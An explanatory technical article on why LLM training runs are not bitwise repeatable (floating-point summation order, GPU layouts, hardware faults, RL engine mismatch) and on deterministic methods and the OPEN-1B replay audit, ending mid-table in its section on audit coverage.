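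In 32-bit floating point, for example, the only whole numbers that can be represented just above 16,777,216 are even. If a = 16,777,216, b = 1, c = 1 and d = −16,777,216, the correct value of a + b + c + d is 2.

| Arrangement | Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU adds all four numbers | ((a + b) + c) + d | 0 |
| Two GPUs add two numbers each | (a + b) + (c + d) | 1 |
| Four GPUs hold one number each and start with b | ((b + c) + d) + a | 2 |

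The last row also depends on how the GPUs exchange their results. If they started with a, the answer would be 0 again. According to Rhyner and colleagues, NVIDIA's communication library NCCL chooses its method based on the size of the message, the number of GPUs and the connections between them. Training software also packs gradients into larger blocks before sending them. Changing the number of GPUs can change this packing, and therefore the order of addition.

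Finally, chips from different vendors can give different results even when they add in the same order. The standard for MXFP4, a 4-bit number format, defines how to store the numbers but leaves the precision, rounding and order of the sums to the manufacturer. Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters, for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs using the vendors' own MXFP4 matrix kernels. Both runs started from the same weights and used the same batches, but their losses differed from the first step. The median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on source code, with maxima of 13.34% and 20.10%. The number of GPUs can't explain the difference, because runs with one GPU and four GPUs gave identical losses on each vendor's hardware. Those losses matched because the researchers had chosen a four-GPU arrangement that did not divide any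 sums.

### Two GPUs against four

In another experiment, Rhyner and colleagues did divide the sums, using tensor parallelism. They ran Qwen3-8B-Base on two GPUs and on four, before any training, and compared the most probable next token at each position. Going from two GPUs to four changed 18 times as many of these tokens in MXFP4 as in BF16 (bfloat16, a 16-bit format). Repeating the two-GPU run gave the same bits in either format, so the change of layout caused the differences.

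The coarseness of the 4-bit format probably explains much of this. MXFP4 stores numbers in blocks of 32 with a common scale. Each number's magnitude must be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 times that scale. If a last-bit difference moves a value from just below 2.5 to just above it, the stored number jumps from 2 to 3. BF16 has 127 values between 2 and 4, so a similar jump there changes the number by only about 0.6%. A new layout can also change which 32 numbers form a block, and therefore their scale.

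The factor of 18 does not show how many tokens changed, but a small test of text generation gives some idea. The researchers had a related model answer 32 general-knowledge questions one at a time on a single GPU, then in batches of four on four GPUs. In BF16, 7 of the 32 answers changed. In MXFP4, all 32 changed, although batching alone had changed only one.

### What failures add to a long run

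A recipe lists the data and settings of a run, but not the hardware failures that will occur during it. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pre-training, of which 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The cluster had 16,384 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures. The GPUs work in step, so a single failure can force the whole job to restart.

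*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, or about nine a day at eight GPUs per server. On the same assumption, Llama 3's daily rate was 3.8 per 1,000 servers, so the newer servers failed less often, but the larger cluster still stopped more often.

After a failure, the software reloads the latest checkpoint and continues. The restart need not change the result if the software is deterministic and the number and arrangement of GPUs stay the same. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the 480-GPU training run for its 65-billion-parameter model had hardware problems almost every week. The team kept four spare servers for these failures, and each time it replaced the failed server and relaunched the job.

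When chips fail, some systems continue training with fewer chips to avoid waiting for replacements. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a run with several hardware interruptions an hour. The software drops the affected group of chips and resumes within tens of seconds, instead of waiting ten minutes or more for healthy machines. Training then continues at about 97% of its normal speed until the group recovers. Unless the software is designed to prevent it, dividing the same work among fewer chips changes the order in which numbers are added. These changes occur when chips fail, and nobody can reproduce the timing of those failures.

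Rhyner and colleagues changed the number and arrangement of GPUs every 40 steps during training. With ordinary MXFP4 arithmetic, the losses matched those of an uninterrupted one-GPU run until the first change, diverged at step 41, and later differed by up to 4.2%. When the researchers stopped and resumed at the same points but stayed on one GPU, the losses remained identical to those of the uninterrupted run.

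### Wrong numbers without an error message

Some faults do not stop the run. In silent data corruption, hardware returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Google's first *Gemini* report (2023) describes such events as extremely rare, but Google expected one to affect the run every week or two because of the scale of its training. To find the faulty chips, Google used deterministic replay, which repeats a computation from the same starting point. On a deterministic system, healthy chips return the same bits each time, so a difference indicates a fault. If healthy chips also disagreed in the last bits, engineers would find it much harder to tell corruption from rounding differences.

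By Gemini 2.5, the software replayed a step as soon as its metrics looked suspicious and compared checksums from each chip to locate the fault. Locating a fault took a few minutes, whereas on earlier runs it could take many hours. The software replayed about 0.25% of steps and found genuine corruption in 6% of those replays, or about one in every 6,700 training steps. The true rate may be higher, since the software replayed only suspicious-looking steps.

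Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, suggest that much corruption would not look suspicious. They obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both servers in a pair trained the same model with deterministic software, so any difference came from the faulty hardware. On the worst server, 2.9% of the values in one attention calculation were wrong, while on several others the rate was below one in 100 million. The errors came in bursts, and some values were wrong by a factor of more than 100. Even so, the gradient error at any one step never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

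When the researchers let these errors accumulate, the faulty servers' losses stayed nearly identical to the healthy servers', but the weights drifted apart. One server made no errors until about step 450, after which its weights quickly moved away from the correct ones. Most servers drifted at about the same speed, even though their error rates were very different. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only trigger the divergence and that the training process determines how fast it grows.

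A developer who watches the loss may notice corruption late or not at all. The ByteDance system described in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* checks for a fivefold jump in the loss or the gradient, by which time the error has already affected training. The experiments by Ma and colleagues make the effects more visible than usual, because each model ran entirely on one faulty server. In a large cluster, one such server would contribute only a small part of each gradient.

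More recent work examines which errors matter. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that some faults resemble harmless noise, while others cause spikes in the loss or lasting changes in the weights. In their tests on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, detecting a suspicious update and recomputing the latest step limited the damage. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into different parts of the calculation in *TrainSDC*. On the forward pass, the lasting deviations came from faults in the part of attention that determines which earlier tokens are relevant. Protecting the most vulnerable parts kept training close to a fault-free run and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time on two models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

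### Why a last-bit difference can grow

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so an early difference affects all later steps. Suppose two runs use the same batches and their weights differ by a tiny amount d in some direction. If h is the curvature of the loss in that direction, one step of the simple rule above turns the difference into approximately

(1 − ηh) d

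Each training step multiplies a small difference between two runs by a factor that depends on how the loss curves. Where the loss curves gently upwards, like the inside of a bowl, the factor is between −1 and 1 and the difference shrinks. The difference grows where the loss curves downwards, or where it curves upwards so steeply that each step overshoots. If the factor were 1.01 at every step, the difference would be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps.

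Summers and Dinneen showed how a tiny difference grows during training, using an image classifier. They trained it deterministically, then repeated the training with one randomly chosen weight changed by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training both models scored about 90%, but their weights were very different. A single-layer network, whose loss is bowl-shaped, did not diverge in this way.

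In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) examined when training is sensitive to small changes. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, altered one copy slightly and trained both copies with identical data and random numbers. They then mixed the finished networks' weights in varying proportions. If the mixtures had a much higher loss than the two networks, the networks had settled into separate low-loss regions. Altering a single weight early in training was enough to cause this, but the same change later in training was not. A longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually, made training more stable but did not remove the early sensitivity.

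Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between the weights does not grow exponentially over training, so a constant growth factor describes at most a short stretch of a run. Pre-trained networks were far more stable than newly initialised ones, although more pre-training made some language models less stable.

In an earlier study, Summers and Dinneen trained their models identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and then allowed random variation. The final accuracies varied almost as much as when variation was allowed from the start. This seems to conflict with the results of Kwok and colleagues, but the experiments differed. Summers and Dinneen let the variation continue at every later step and measured the spread of accuracies, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change and measured how far the networks separated. Rounding differences keep arising in an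 ordinary run, so insensitivity to a single small change late in training does not guarantee a repeatable result.

### The same score, different answers

Two models trained with the same recipe can differ in the exact bits of their weights, in their answers to particular questions, or in their average scores. Different answers affect the people who ask those questions, even if the average scores are the same.

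Early experiments on image classifiers tried to measure how much of the variation came from the hardware. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) measured a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different seeds. They concluded that GPU arithmetic dominated the variation, since runs with fixed seeds varied about 74% as much as runs with different seeds. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 models for each of several sources of variation while holding the others fixed, and their results show that this percentage is not the hardware's share of the total.

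| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Images on which two models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random alterations of the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| Everything | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Each source alone produced nearly as much variation as all of them together, and so did changing the last bit of one initial weight. The effects don't simply add up, because once training has amplified one difference, a second adds little. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) confirmed the pattern for three sources of randomness, with 4,000 runs per setting. Any one source gave as much variation as all three after 64 passes through the data, but 25% to 40% less after a single pass, because the differences had had less time to grow.

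The accuracies in the table barely vary, yet any two models give different answers for more than one image in ten. Accuracy for a single class can also change much more than the average. In an earlier study by Pham and colleagues, summarised in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), differences in hardware and software implementation alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and the accuracy for a single class by up to 52.4%.

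Van der Wal and colleagues found the same contrast in language models. They compared models trained from ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds. Agreement on individual answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions where chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer about 62.5% of the time.

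Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers in accuracy, and the loss had spiked in both. A developer who trained only once could have got either of them. The seeds changed the initial weights and the data together, so the study can't separate their effects or measure the effects of hardware. The models are also small, and they are often wrong, which leaves them more room to disagree than accurate models have. Two models that each answer 95% of the questions correctly, for example, must agree on at least 90%.

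Ma and colleagues directly compared the effects of seeds and faulty hardware. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters, on several sets of questions. The table shows the accuracy on two of the sets and the share of answers that differed from the first model's.

| Fine-tuned on | CosmosQA accuracy | Different answers | MathQA accuracy | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
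| Healthy server | 90.79% | – | 37.22% | – |
| Healthy server, new data order | 89.50% | 6.70% | 38.83% | 56.75% |
| Faulty server 11 | 90.61% | 4.54% | 36.82% | 38.53% |
| Faulty server 6 | 0.00% | 100.00% | 36.92% | 36.82% |

A new data order changed more than half of the answers on MathQA but moved the accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. Faulty hardware usually changed fewer answers than a new data order did. The exception was server 6 on CosmosQA, where the loss spiked near the end of training and the finished model answered nothing correctly. Similar spikes came earlier on two other servers, and the model recovered. A server's error rate did not predict how much it damaged the model. In the researchers' separate test of the calculations, server 11 had the highest error rate, in an attention calculation where server 6 produced only about two wrong values per billion.

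Machine-learning researchers call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce models that do equally well on a test but behave differently in ways the test does not measure. The test is like an incomplete program specification, which two programs can satisfy while behaving differently.

### When sampling and training disagree

Small numerical differences can also interfere with a single run of reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers often use a sampling engine to generate answers quickly and a separate training engine to recalculate the answers' probabilities and update the weights. Zhang and colleagues explain that the sampling engine often divides each matrix multiplication among several GPUs, while the training engine typically does not. The two engines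 can therefore assign different probabilities to the same token, even with the same weights.

A standard method called REINFORCE shows why this matters. Its expected update is

θ ← θ + μ · E[R(a) ∇ log π_train(a)], with a drawn from π_sample

where θ stands for the weights, μ for the learning rate, a for the answer and R(a) for its reward. The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ, and π_train and π_sample are the probabilities that the two engines assign. The method assumes that these probabilities are equal, which makes the training "on-policy", meaning that the model learns from its own current behaviour.

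Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and both earn a reward of 1. The training engine gives each a probability of 50%. If θ is the score that favours A over B, the gradient term is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With equal sampling, the average update is zero, as it should be when neither answer is better. If the sampling engine draws A 52% of the time, the average becomes 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02, and the update makes A more probable only because of the numerical mismatch between the engines. Many methods subtract the average reward first, which makes the update zero in this example, but the model still learns from answers sampled with different probabilities than the formula assumes.

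The differences can accumulate over a long answer. If the training engine gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 0.1% higher than the sampling engine does, it gives the whole answer 2.7 times the probability. In practice, differences in opposite directions partly cancel. Some methods weight each token by the ratio of its probabilities before and after an update. Yang and colleagues point out that when the engines compute different probabilities, this ratio partly measures the difference between the engines instead of the effect of the update.

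Zhang and colleagues warn that the mismatch can destabilize training or even make it collapse. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A small numerical difference can send a token to different subnetworks, which changes its probability much more.

Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to repeat a run. Two pre-training runs whose numbers differ in the last bits can still read the same data in the same order, but in reinforcement learning, once the two models behave differently, they also generate different data to learn from. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early experiment that left GPU arithmetic as the only source of variation. The runs performed almost identically at first, then diverged as the models learned from increasingly different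 experiences.

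## Making a training run repeatable bit for bit

Engineers can remove the differences that arithmetic, software and cluster layout introduce into a training run. The overhead depends on what may change between the original run and the repeat. Rhyner and colleagues distinguish three goals, all of which a bitwise reproducible run meets. Run-to-run invariance is another name for determinism. Parallelization invariance means the bits also stay the same when the parallelism layout changes, such as when a job moves from four GPUs to two. Hardware invariance means chips from different vendors produce the same bits.

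Not everyone needs all three kinds of repeatability. An engineer who replays a training step to find a faulty chip needs only determinism, because the replay runs on the original cluster. A team that loses some GPUs and wants to continue without affecting the result also needs the computation to give the same bits when it is split differently across GPUs. An outside auditor probably has different hardware, and much less of it, and so also needs the bits to match across types of hardware.

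Determinism alone can add little overhead. Rhyner and colleagues compare earlier systems and list an overhead of 2% for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models. EasyScale keeps results identical bit for bit when the number of GPUs sharing a batch changes. Its reported overhead was below 1%, but rose to 236% for image-recognition networks when the type of GPU also changed.

A sum is repeatable if every machine adds the numbers in the same order, or if the sum is exact, so that the order doesn't matter. In the earlier example, the sum of 16,777,216, 1, 1 and −16,777,216 was 0, 1 or 2, depending on the order. If every machine adds the first pair, then the second pair, and then combines the two results, the answer is always 1, which is wrong but repeatable. Machines that keep enough digits to avoid rounding all get the correct answer, 2, in any order.

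### Fixing the order of addition

Most operations in a training step need few changes to become deterministic. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that matrix multiplications in large-batch training usually contain enough separate sums to keep a GPU busy, so a kernel doesn't have to split any one sum among several cores. The exception is the backward pass of attention, which runs significantly slower when made deterministic.

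Attention compares each token's query with other tokens' keys. Each core handles one block of keys, so the gradient for a block of queries is a sum of contributions from many cores. The deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, makes the cores add their contributions in a fixed order instead of whenever they are ready. If the cores all start with the same block of queries, they have to wait their turn. Qiang and colleagues found that this mode can reduce the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%.

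They blame the schedule for the loss, not the fixed order itself. In their DASH method, each core starts with a different block of queries and then works through the rest in a circle. With four cores and four blocks, the schedule looks like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core 0 | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
| Core 1 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 0 |
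| Core 2 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 0 | Block 1 |
| Core 3 | Block 3 | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 |

No two cores work on the same block at once, so none has to wait. Each block still receives its contributions in a fixed order, which for block 0 is cores 0, 3, 2 and 1.

In most language models a token can attend only to earlier tokens, which gives some cores much more work than others. DASH therefore pairs long tasks with short ones. In theory, this schedule takes little more than half as long as the standard deterministic one, but in tests the backward pass was at most 1.28 times as fast, and an entire layer of the model was about 5% faster on average. The theoretical figure excludes the time cores need to signal each other, and with the longest sequences and no restriction on attention, DASH was slightly slower than the standard method. Even if its best speedup applied to the worst case,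 the backward pass would run at only about 80% of its nondeterministic speed.

The Chinese company DeepSeek fixed the order of operations throughout the software for a production model. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes kernels that are deterministic and batch-invariant. For the attention gradients, each core adds into its own buffer, and a later step sums the buffers in a fixed order. The cores don't have to wait their turn to add, but the separate buffers take more memory.

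DeepSeek-V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so a GPU that holds one subnetwork receives tokens from many other GPUs. If the senders determine during the run where to write their data in the receiver's memory, the token order varies between runs. DeepSeek fixes the order on each sender in advance and gives each sender a separate part of the receiver's buffer. It also replaced NVIDIA's cuBLAS matrix library with its own.

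DeepSeek describes the overhead as minimal but gives no overall figure. It wants determinism to help its engineers find hardware and software faults, trace sudden jumps in the loss, and make training and inference agree. These are internal uses on DeepSeek's own hardware, and the company does not claim that its training produces the same bits on other vendors' chips. Outsiders could not check such a claim without the training data and the full recipe. Donaghy and colleagues class DeepSeek's models as open-weight, meaning that developers publish the weights but disclose the data and methods only to varying degrees.

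### Keeping the order when the number of GPUs changes

A fixed order on each GPU is not enough if the number of GPUs changes, because the partial sums then cover different numbers. Zhang and colleagues solve this for tensor parallelism with a method called TBIK, which arranges every sum as a binary tree. For eight numbers, the tree is

((x1 + x2) + (x3 + x4)) + ((x5 + x6) + (x7 + x8))

One GPU can calculate the whole expression. Two GPUs can each calculate one half, then add their results together. Four GPUs can each add one pair, then combine the sums in the order set by the brackets. The additions are grouped the same way in every arrangement, so the rounding is the same.

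With TBIK, each prompt produced the same answer in every combination of batch size and GPU count, in tests of several models with 9 or 12 combinations. Without it, Qwen3-8B gave twelve different answers in twelve combinations on a set of competition mathematics problems. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the number of different answers to about eight.

With the method, Qwen3-8B took 22% to 63% longer to generate answers on four GPUs. Roughly half of the extra time came from the batch-invariant kernels and the rest from the trees. Zhang and colleagues' matrix kernel reaches about 63% of the speed of cuBLAS in bf16, but they describe it as a demonstration and have not fully optimised it.

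In a small reinforcement-learning experiment, TBIK also made the probabilities from the engine that samples answers exactly match those from the engine that trains on them. With TBIK, a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 73% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary arithmetic. One small experiment is weak evidence for a gain of that size. TBIK does not make results match across different types of GPU.

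### Finding kernels that give the same bits

Fixing the order of additions by hand conflicts with autotuning, which may choose a kernel that adds in a different order. Yang and colleagues developed a checker that can tell which kernels agree without running them. It reads two compiled kernels and reconstructs the tree of additions behind each output. Swapping the two numbers in an addition makes no difference, but grouping the additions differently does. If the trees match, the kernels give the same bits on every input.

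No test can cover every input. Rhyner and colleagues also note that engineers usually check only that a new kernel matches a reference within a tolerance, because the two add numbers in different orders, and that such a test can accept an incorrect kernel.

The checker is sound, so it never declares two kernels equal when they are not, but it sometimes fails to recognise that two kernels agree. It sorted versions of matrix multiplication into exactly the right groups, but for some simpler operations it produced up to about 2.5 times as many groups as necessary. An autotuner can use the checker to search for the fastest kernel within one group, so that tuning no longer changes the result. NVIDIA's and AMD's assembly languages each have their own checker. Both checkers work on the last readable form of the code, so the vendor's assembler, which may still rearrange additions, has to be trusted.

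Yang and colleagues also worked out how the closed cuBLAS library orders its additions. They wrote open kernels that matched it bit for bit on three types of NVIDIA GPU, except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS. Someone could therefore repeat a cuBLAS calculation using code that anyone can read.

Adding numbers in a fixed order can still be fast. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 steps, but a balanced tree needs only 10 rounds because many additions happen at the same time. When the researchers made a compiler use balanced trees, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10% of their unrestricted speed, including five that got faster.

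### Making the sum exact

Adding numbers in a fixed order does not guarantee identical results when chips from different vendors round differently. Computing the sum exactly avoids this problem. The traditional way to do so is to use an accumulator wide enough to hold every possible value. For 64-bit numbers, Yang and colleagues give its width as 2,098 bits for a simple sum and 4,288 bits for a sum of products. Arithmetic on such wide numbers takes several times as much computation as usual.

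*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) uses a less demanding variant for the attention gradients. Before any core adds its contribution, the software calculates an upper limit for the total and uses it to choose a grid of evenly spaced values. Each core rounds its contribution to the grid, and the GPU adds the results as whole numbers. Suppose the grid consists of hundredths and the contributions are 0.123, 0.456 and 0.789. They become 12, 46 and 79 hundredths, which add up to 1.37 in any order. The true sum is 1.368, so the result is slightly off, but by the same amount every time. The real grid is much finer, with 30 bits for the total.

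The cores no longer have to wait for one another. On an NVIDIA H100, this deterministic backward pass was up to 1.84 times as fast as the deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and 4, and up to 1.05 times as fast as the fastest nondeterministic kernel. The method covers only attention, where determinism had caused the largest slowdown.

Rhyner and colleagues go further with CertiSum, which makes all the matrix multiplications and attention sums in a training step exact. CertiSum relies on the coarseness of the 4-bit format MXFP4. Each MXFP4 number is a whole number from −12 to 12, multiplied by half the scale of its block. The scales are powers of two, so every number in a row is a whole multiple of the same small unit. A matrix multiplication then consists of sums of products of whole numbers, a_k × b_k.

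The GPU adds these products in 32-bit floating point, which has 24 significant binary digits and can represent every whole number up to 2^24 exactly. CertiSum tests whether

T = Σ |a_k × b_k| < 2^24

No partial sum can be larger than T, whichever products it includes, so if the test succeeds, the GPU never has to round. Its fast built-in operation then gives the exact result regardless of the order of the additions. A separate check ensures that the unit is neither too large nor too small for the format.

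Calculating T for every output would take as much work as the multiplication itself. Instead, CertiSum records three numbers for each row when it converts the row to 4 bits: the sum of the absolute values (L), the largest absolute value (M) and the sum of the squares (Q). T can't exceed the smallest of L_a × M_b, M_a × L_b and √(Q_a × Q_b). For the rows a = (3, −4, 12, 1) and b = (2, 6, −1, 8), these bounds are 160, 204 and about 133.6, so T is at most about 133.6.

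| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L_a × M_b | 20 × 8 | 160 |
| M_a × L_b | 12 × 17 | 204 |
| √(Q_a × Q_b) | √(170 × 105) | 133.6 |
| T itself | 6 + 24 + 12 + 8 | 50 |

The best of the three limits is well above the true value but far below 2^24, about 16.8 million, so the test passes. If every block in both rows had the same scale, the largest product would be 144, and sums of up to about 116,000 products would always pass. The test fails when scales differ widely. A block whose scale is 1,024 times the smallest one can contain the whole number 12,288, and a single product of two such numbers is about 151 million, which already exceeds 2^24.

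If the first test fails, CertiSum tries two more precise ones, and if those fail too, it recalculates the output with a slower, exact method. The first result can be correct even if it fails the test. On a collection of educational web text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of the outputs. But CertiSum skips the tests for attention and for nearly all the multiplications that produce weight gradients, and sends them straight to the slower exact kernels. These operations account for 46% to 68% of the arithmetic in a step's matrix multiplications.

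When several GPUs share a sum, they combine their partial results before rounding anything. The 4-bit blocks must also contain the same numbers in every layout, so CertiSum assigns each number to a block by its position in the whole matrix, not on one GPU.

Rhyner and colleagues used CertiSum to repeat their 200-step comparison of AMD and NVIDIA hardware. This time the losses matched at every step, as did the final weights and optimizer states (the running averages used to scale updates). As before, the four-GPU arrangement did not split any sum between GPUs. In their other test, on AMD hardware only, the run with changing layouts now ended with the same bits as a single-GPU run. The runs were short. At 4,096 tokens per step, the cross-vendor test used about 820,000 tokens, fewer than OPEN-1B processed in a single step.

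Compared with a version that had the same structure but used ordinary 4-bit arithmetic, CertiSum made a training step 11.8% to 60.5% slower with large inputs and 15.4% to 77.3% slower with smaller ones. CertiSum was still often faster than 16-bit training, because 4-bit arithmetic is so fast. Training on source code instead of web text lengthened CertiSum's steps by 16% to 22%, mostly because of extra tests and exact calculations, while step times for the versions without exact sums hardly changed.

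### OPEN-1B: a run that outsiders can replay

OPEN-1B, which the company Gensyn published in September 2026, is the longest of these runs designed for outside checking. Donaghy and colleagues trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs in six servers. They want an outsider with one ordinary computer to be able to replay any training step and get the same bits as the cluster.

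The arithmetic comes from Gensyn's library RepOps, which runs on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. On all of them, it adds numbers in the same order and rounds after each multiplication and again after the addition that follows. Where the hardware differs, RepOps matches the least capable device. Apple GPUs, for example, replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, so RepOps makes the other devices do the same. To average six numbers, an ordinary processor divides by 6, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6. The results can differ in the last bit, so RepOps always multiplies.

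OPEN-1B also uses exact integer sums, which give the same result in any order. Most of its matrix multiplications use 8-bit integers (int8) and add the products as 32-bit integers, and the gradients for the attention queries use 64-bit fixed-point numbers.

To make random numbers repeatable, RepOps calculates each one directly from the seed and a position. With the same seed, the 500th weight always gets the same number, even if the computer has not calculated the first 499. The usual method calculates each number from the previous one. A GPU may divide that sequence among thousands of threads, so the number each weight gets depends on the hardware.

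The training data form a single sequence of numbered windows of text, which depends only on the seed and the list of data files. With R GPUs, window m goes to GPU m mod R. For example, window 61 goes to GPU 13 if there are 48 GPUs and to GPU 5 if there are eight, but its contents and its place in the sequence are the same in both cases.

The GPUs also have to combine their gradients in a fixed order. Within a server, they first exchange data without adding anything. Each GPU then adds the contributions for its share of the weights in order, from GPU 0 to GPU 7. The six servers combine their results as

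((S0 + S1) + (S2 + S3)) + (S4 + S5)

where S0 to S5 are the sums from the individual servers. In a separate measurement, this exchange between six servers took about 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for NVIDIA's standard method.

After every step, the cluster computes a hash of the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state. Gensyn publishes these hashes with a checkpoint every 100 steps. To replay a step, an auditor loads the state from just before it and processes the work of all 48 GPUs one after another. The audit program adds the gradients in the same order as the cluster did, updates the weights and compares the resulting hash with the published one.

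The program therefore imitates the original cluster. A cluster of a different size would read the same data, but it would group the gradients differently unless it also imitated the original. Rhyner and colleagues point out that Donaghy and colleagues claim reproducibility for any number of devices but report no replay on a different number. The published evidence is limited to restarts after engineering problems, which interrupted the run several times. After each restart, the team compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from before the interruption.

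### The cost of OPEN-1B and the effect of int8

Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with an optimised version of the same model in standard PyTorch, the most common machine-learning framework. The table shows tokens processed per second, excluding hashing time.

| | One server | Six servers |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, bf16 | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, bf16 | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, int8 | 42,100 | 217,500 |
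| PyTorch's advantage over RepOps int8 | 6.8 times | 5.2 times |
| PyTorch's advantage over RepOps bf16 | 12.2 times | 8.8 times |

The researchers say reproducible training is about five times slower, but this compares reproducible 8-bit training with ordinary 16-bit training. When both use 16 bits, reproducible training is 8.8 to 12.2 times slower, and int8 recovers part of the lost speed. The gap narrows with more servers mainly because PyTorch spends more of its time waiting for a slow network, so a faster network would probably widen it again. Hashing, which the actual run included, added 6 seconds per step. With it, six servers processed 169,400 tokens per second, about 6.7 times fewer than PyTorch.

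The model also learned less well than a PyTorch version trained with the same recipe in bf16. After 400 billion tokens, its loss was about 0.2 higher, so it gave the correct next token a probability about 18% lower on average (geometric mean). The two runs differed in both number format and arithmetic library, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from reproducibility. A full RepOps run in bf16 could show that. The coarse 8-bit numbers are the more likely cause, because fixing the order of addition normally changes only the last bits and doesn't tend to make the model worse.

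An early failure of the training setup also points to int8. Gradients in the first part of the network grew to more than 1,000, while the rest of the model trained normally. Donaghy and colleagues ruled out the fixed order of addition as the cause, and the problem disappeared when they replaced the 8-bit layers with bf16 ones. Reproducibility still indirectly affects quality, since the team chose int8 over reproducible bf16, which was too slow. The team also used only a tenth as much data as a comparable open model, OLMo 2 1B, partly because of the overhead. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

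### Guarantees, scale and overhead compared

| System | What may change without changing the bits | Largest reported test | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | Nothing, only repeated runs on the same setup | Single model layers, plus internal use on thousands of GPUs | Recovers part of a loss of up to 37.9% in the attention backward pass |
| DeepSeek-V4 | What else is in the batch | Training of a production model | "Minimal", no overall figure |
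| TBIK | Batch size and number of tensor-parallel GPUs (1 to 8) | Inference with 32 billion parameters, training with 1.7 billion | 22% to 63% for inference |
| FoldAttention | What else is in the batch | Attention on one GPU | None for the backward pass at best |
| CertiSum | Parallelism layout and vendor (AMD or NVIDIA) | 200 steps, 8 billion parameters, up to four GPUs | 11.8% to 60.5% with large inputs |
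| OPEN-1B | Replay device (ordinary processor, NVIDIA or Apple GPU) | 80,957 steps, 1.6 billion parameters, 48 GPUs | 5.2 to 6.8 times PyTorch's running time, partly offset by int8 |

The overheads can't be used to rank the systems because they have different baselines. CertiSum's percentage, for example, compares two versions of 4-bit training, while OPEN-1B's factor compares 8-bit training with highly optimised 16-bit training. CertiSum suggests that reproducibility across vendors could add much less overhead than it did for OPEN-1B, but nobody has yet shown this in a run of tens of thousands of steps. DeepSeek has applied determinism to a far larger model, but outsiders cannot replay the run.

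### How much of a run an audit covers

Dividing 400 billion tokens by the usual 4.72 million per step gives about 85,000 steps. The real number is lower, because the batch size changed during training.

| Part of the run | Tokens per step | Approximate number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 billion tokens | 3,145,728 | 1,272 |
| Next 356 billion | 4,718,592 | 75,446 |
| Last 40 billion | 9,437,184 | 4,239 |
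| Total | | 80,957 |

An auditor can't easily replay every step of the run. A single H100, at one-eighth of the speed of an eight-GPU server, would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and about 880 days for the whole run, even without hashing. Gensyn therefore proposes that many people each replay a few steps. A thousand people with one H100 each could cover the run in less than a day.

If the auditors check only a sample, they will probably miss a small change. Suppose the developer altered one step, for example by secretly adding other data, and published the hash of the resulting weights. Only that step will fail a replay, because every later step correctly continues from the altered weights. An auditor who checks 1,000 of the 80,957 steps at random has a 1.2% chance of choosing the altered one.

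| Altered steps | Chance that 1,000 random replays find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
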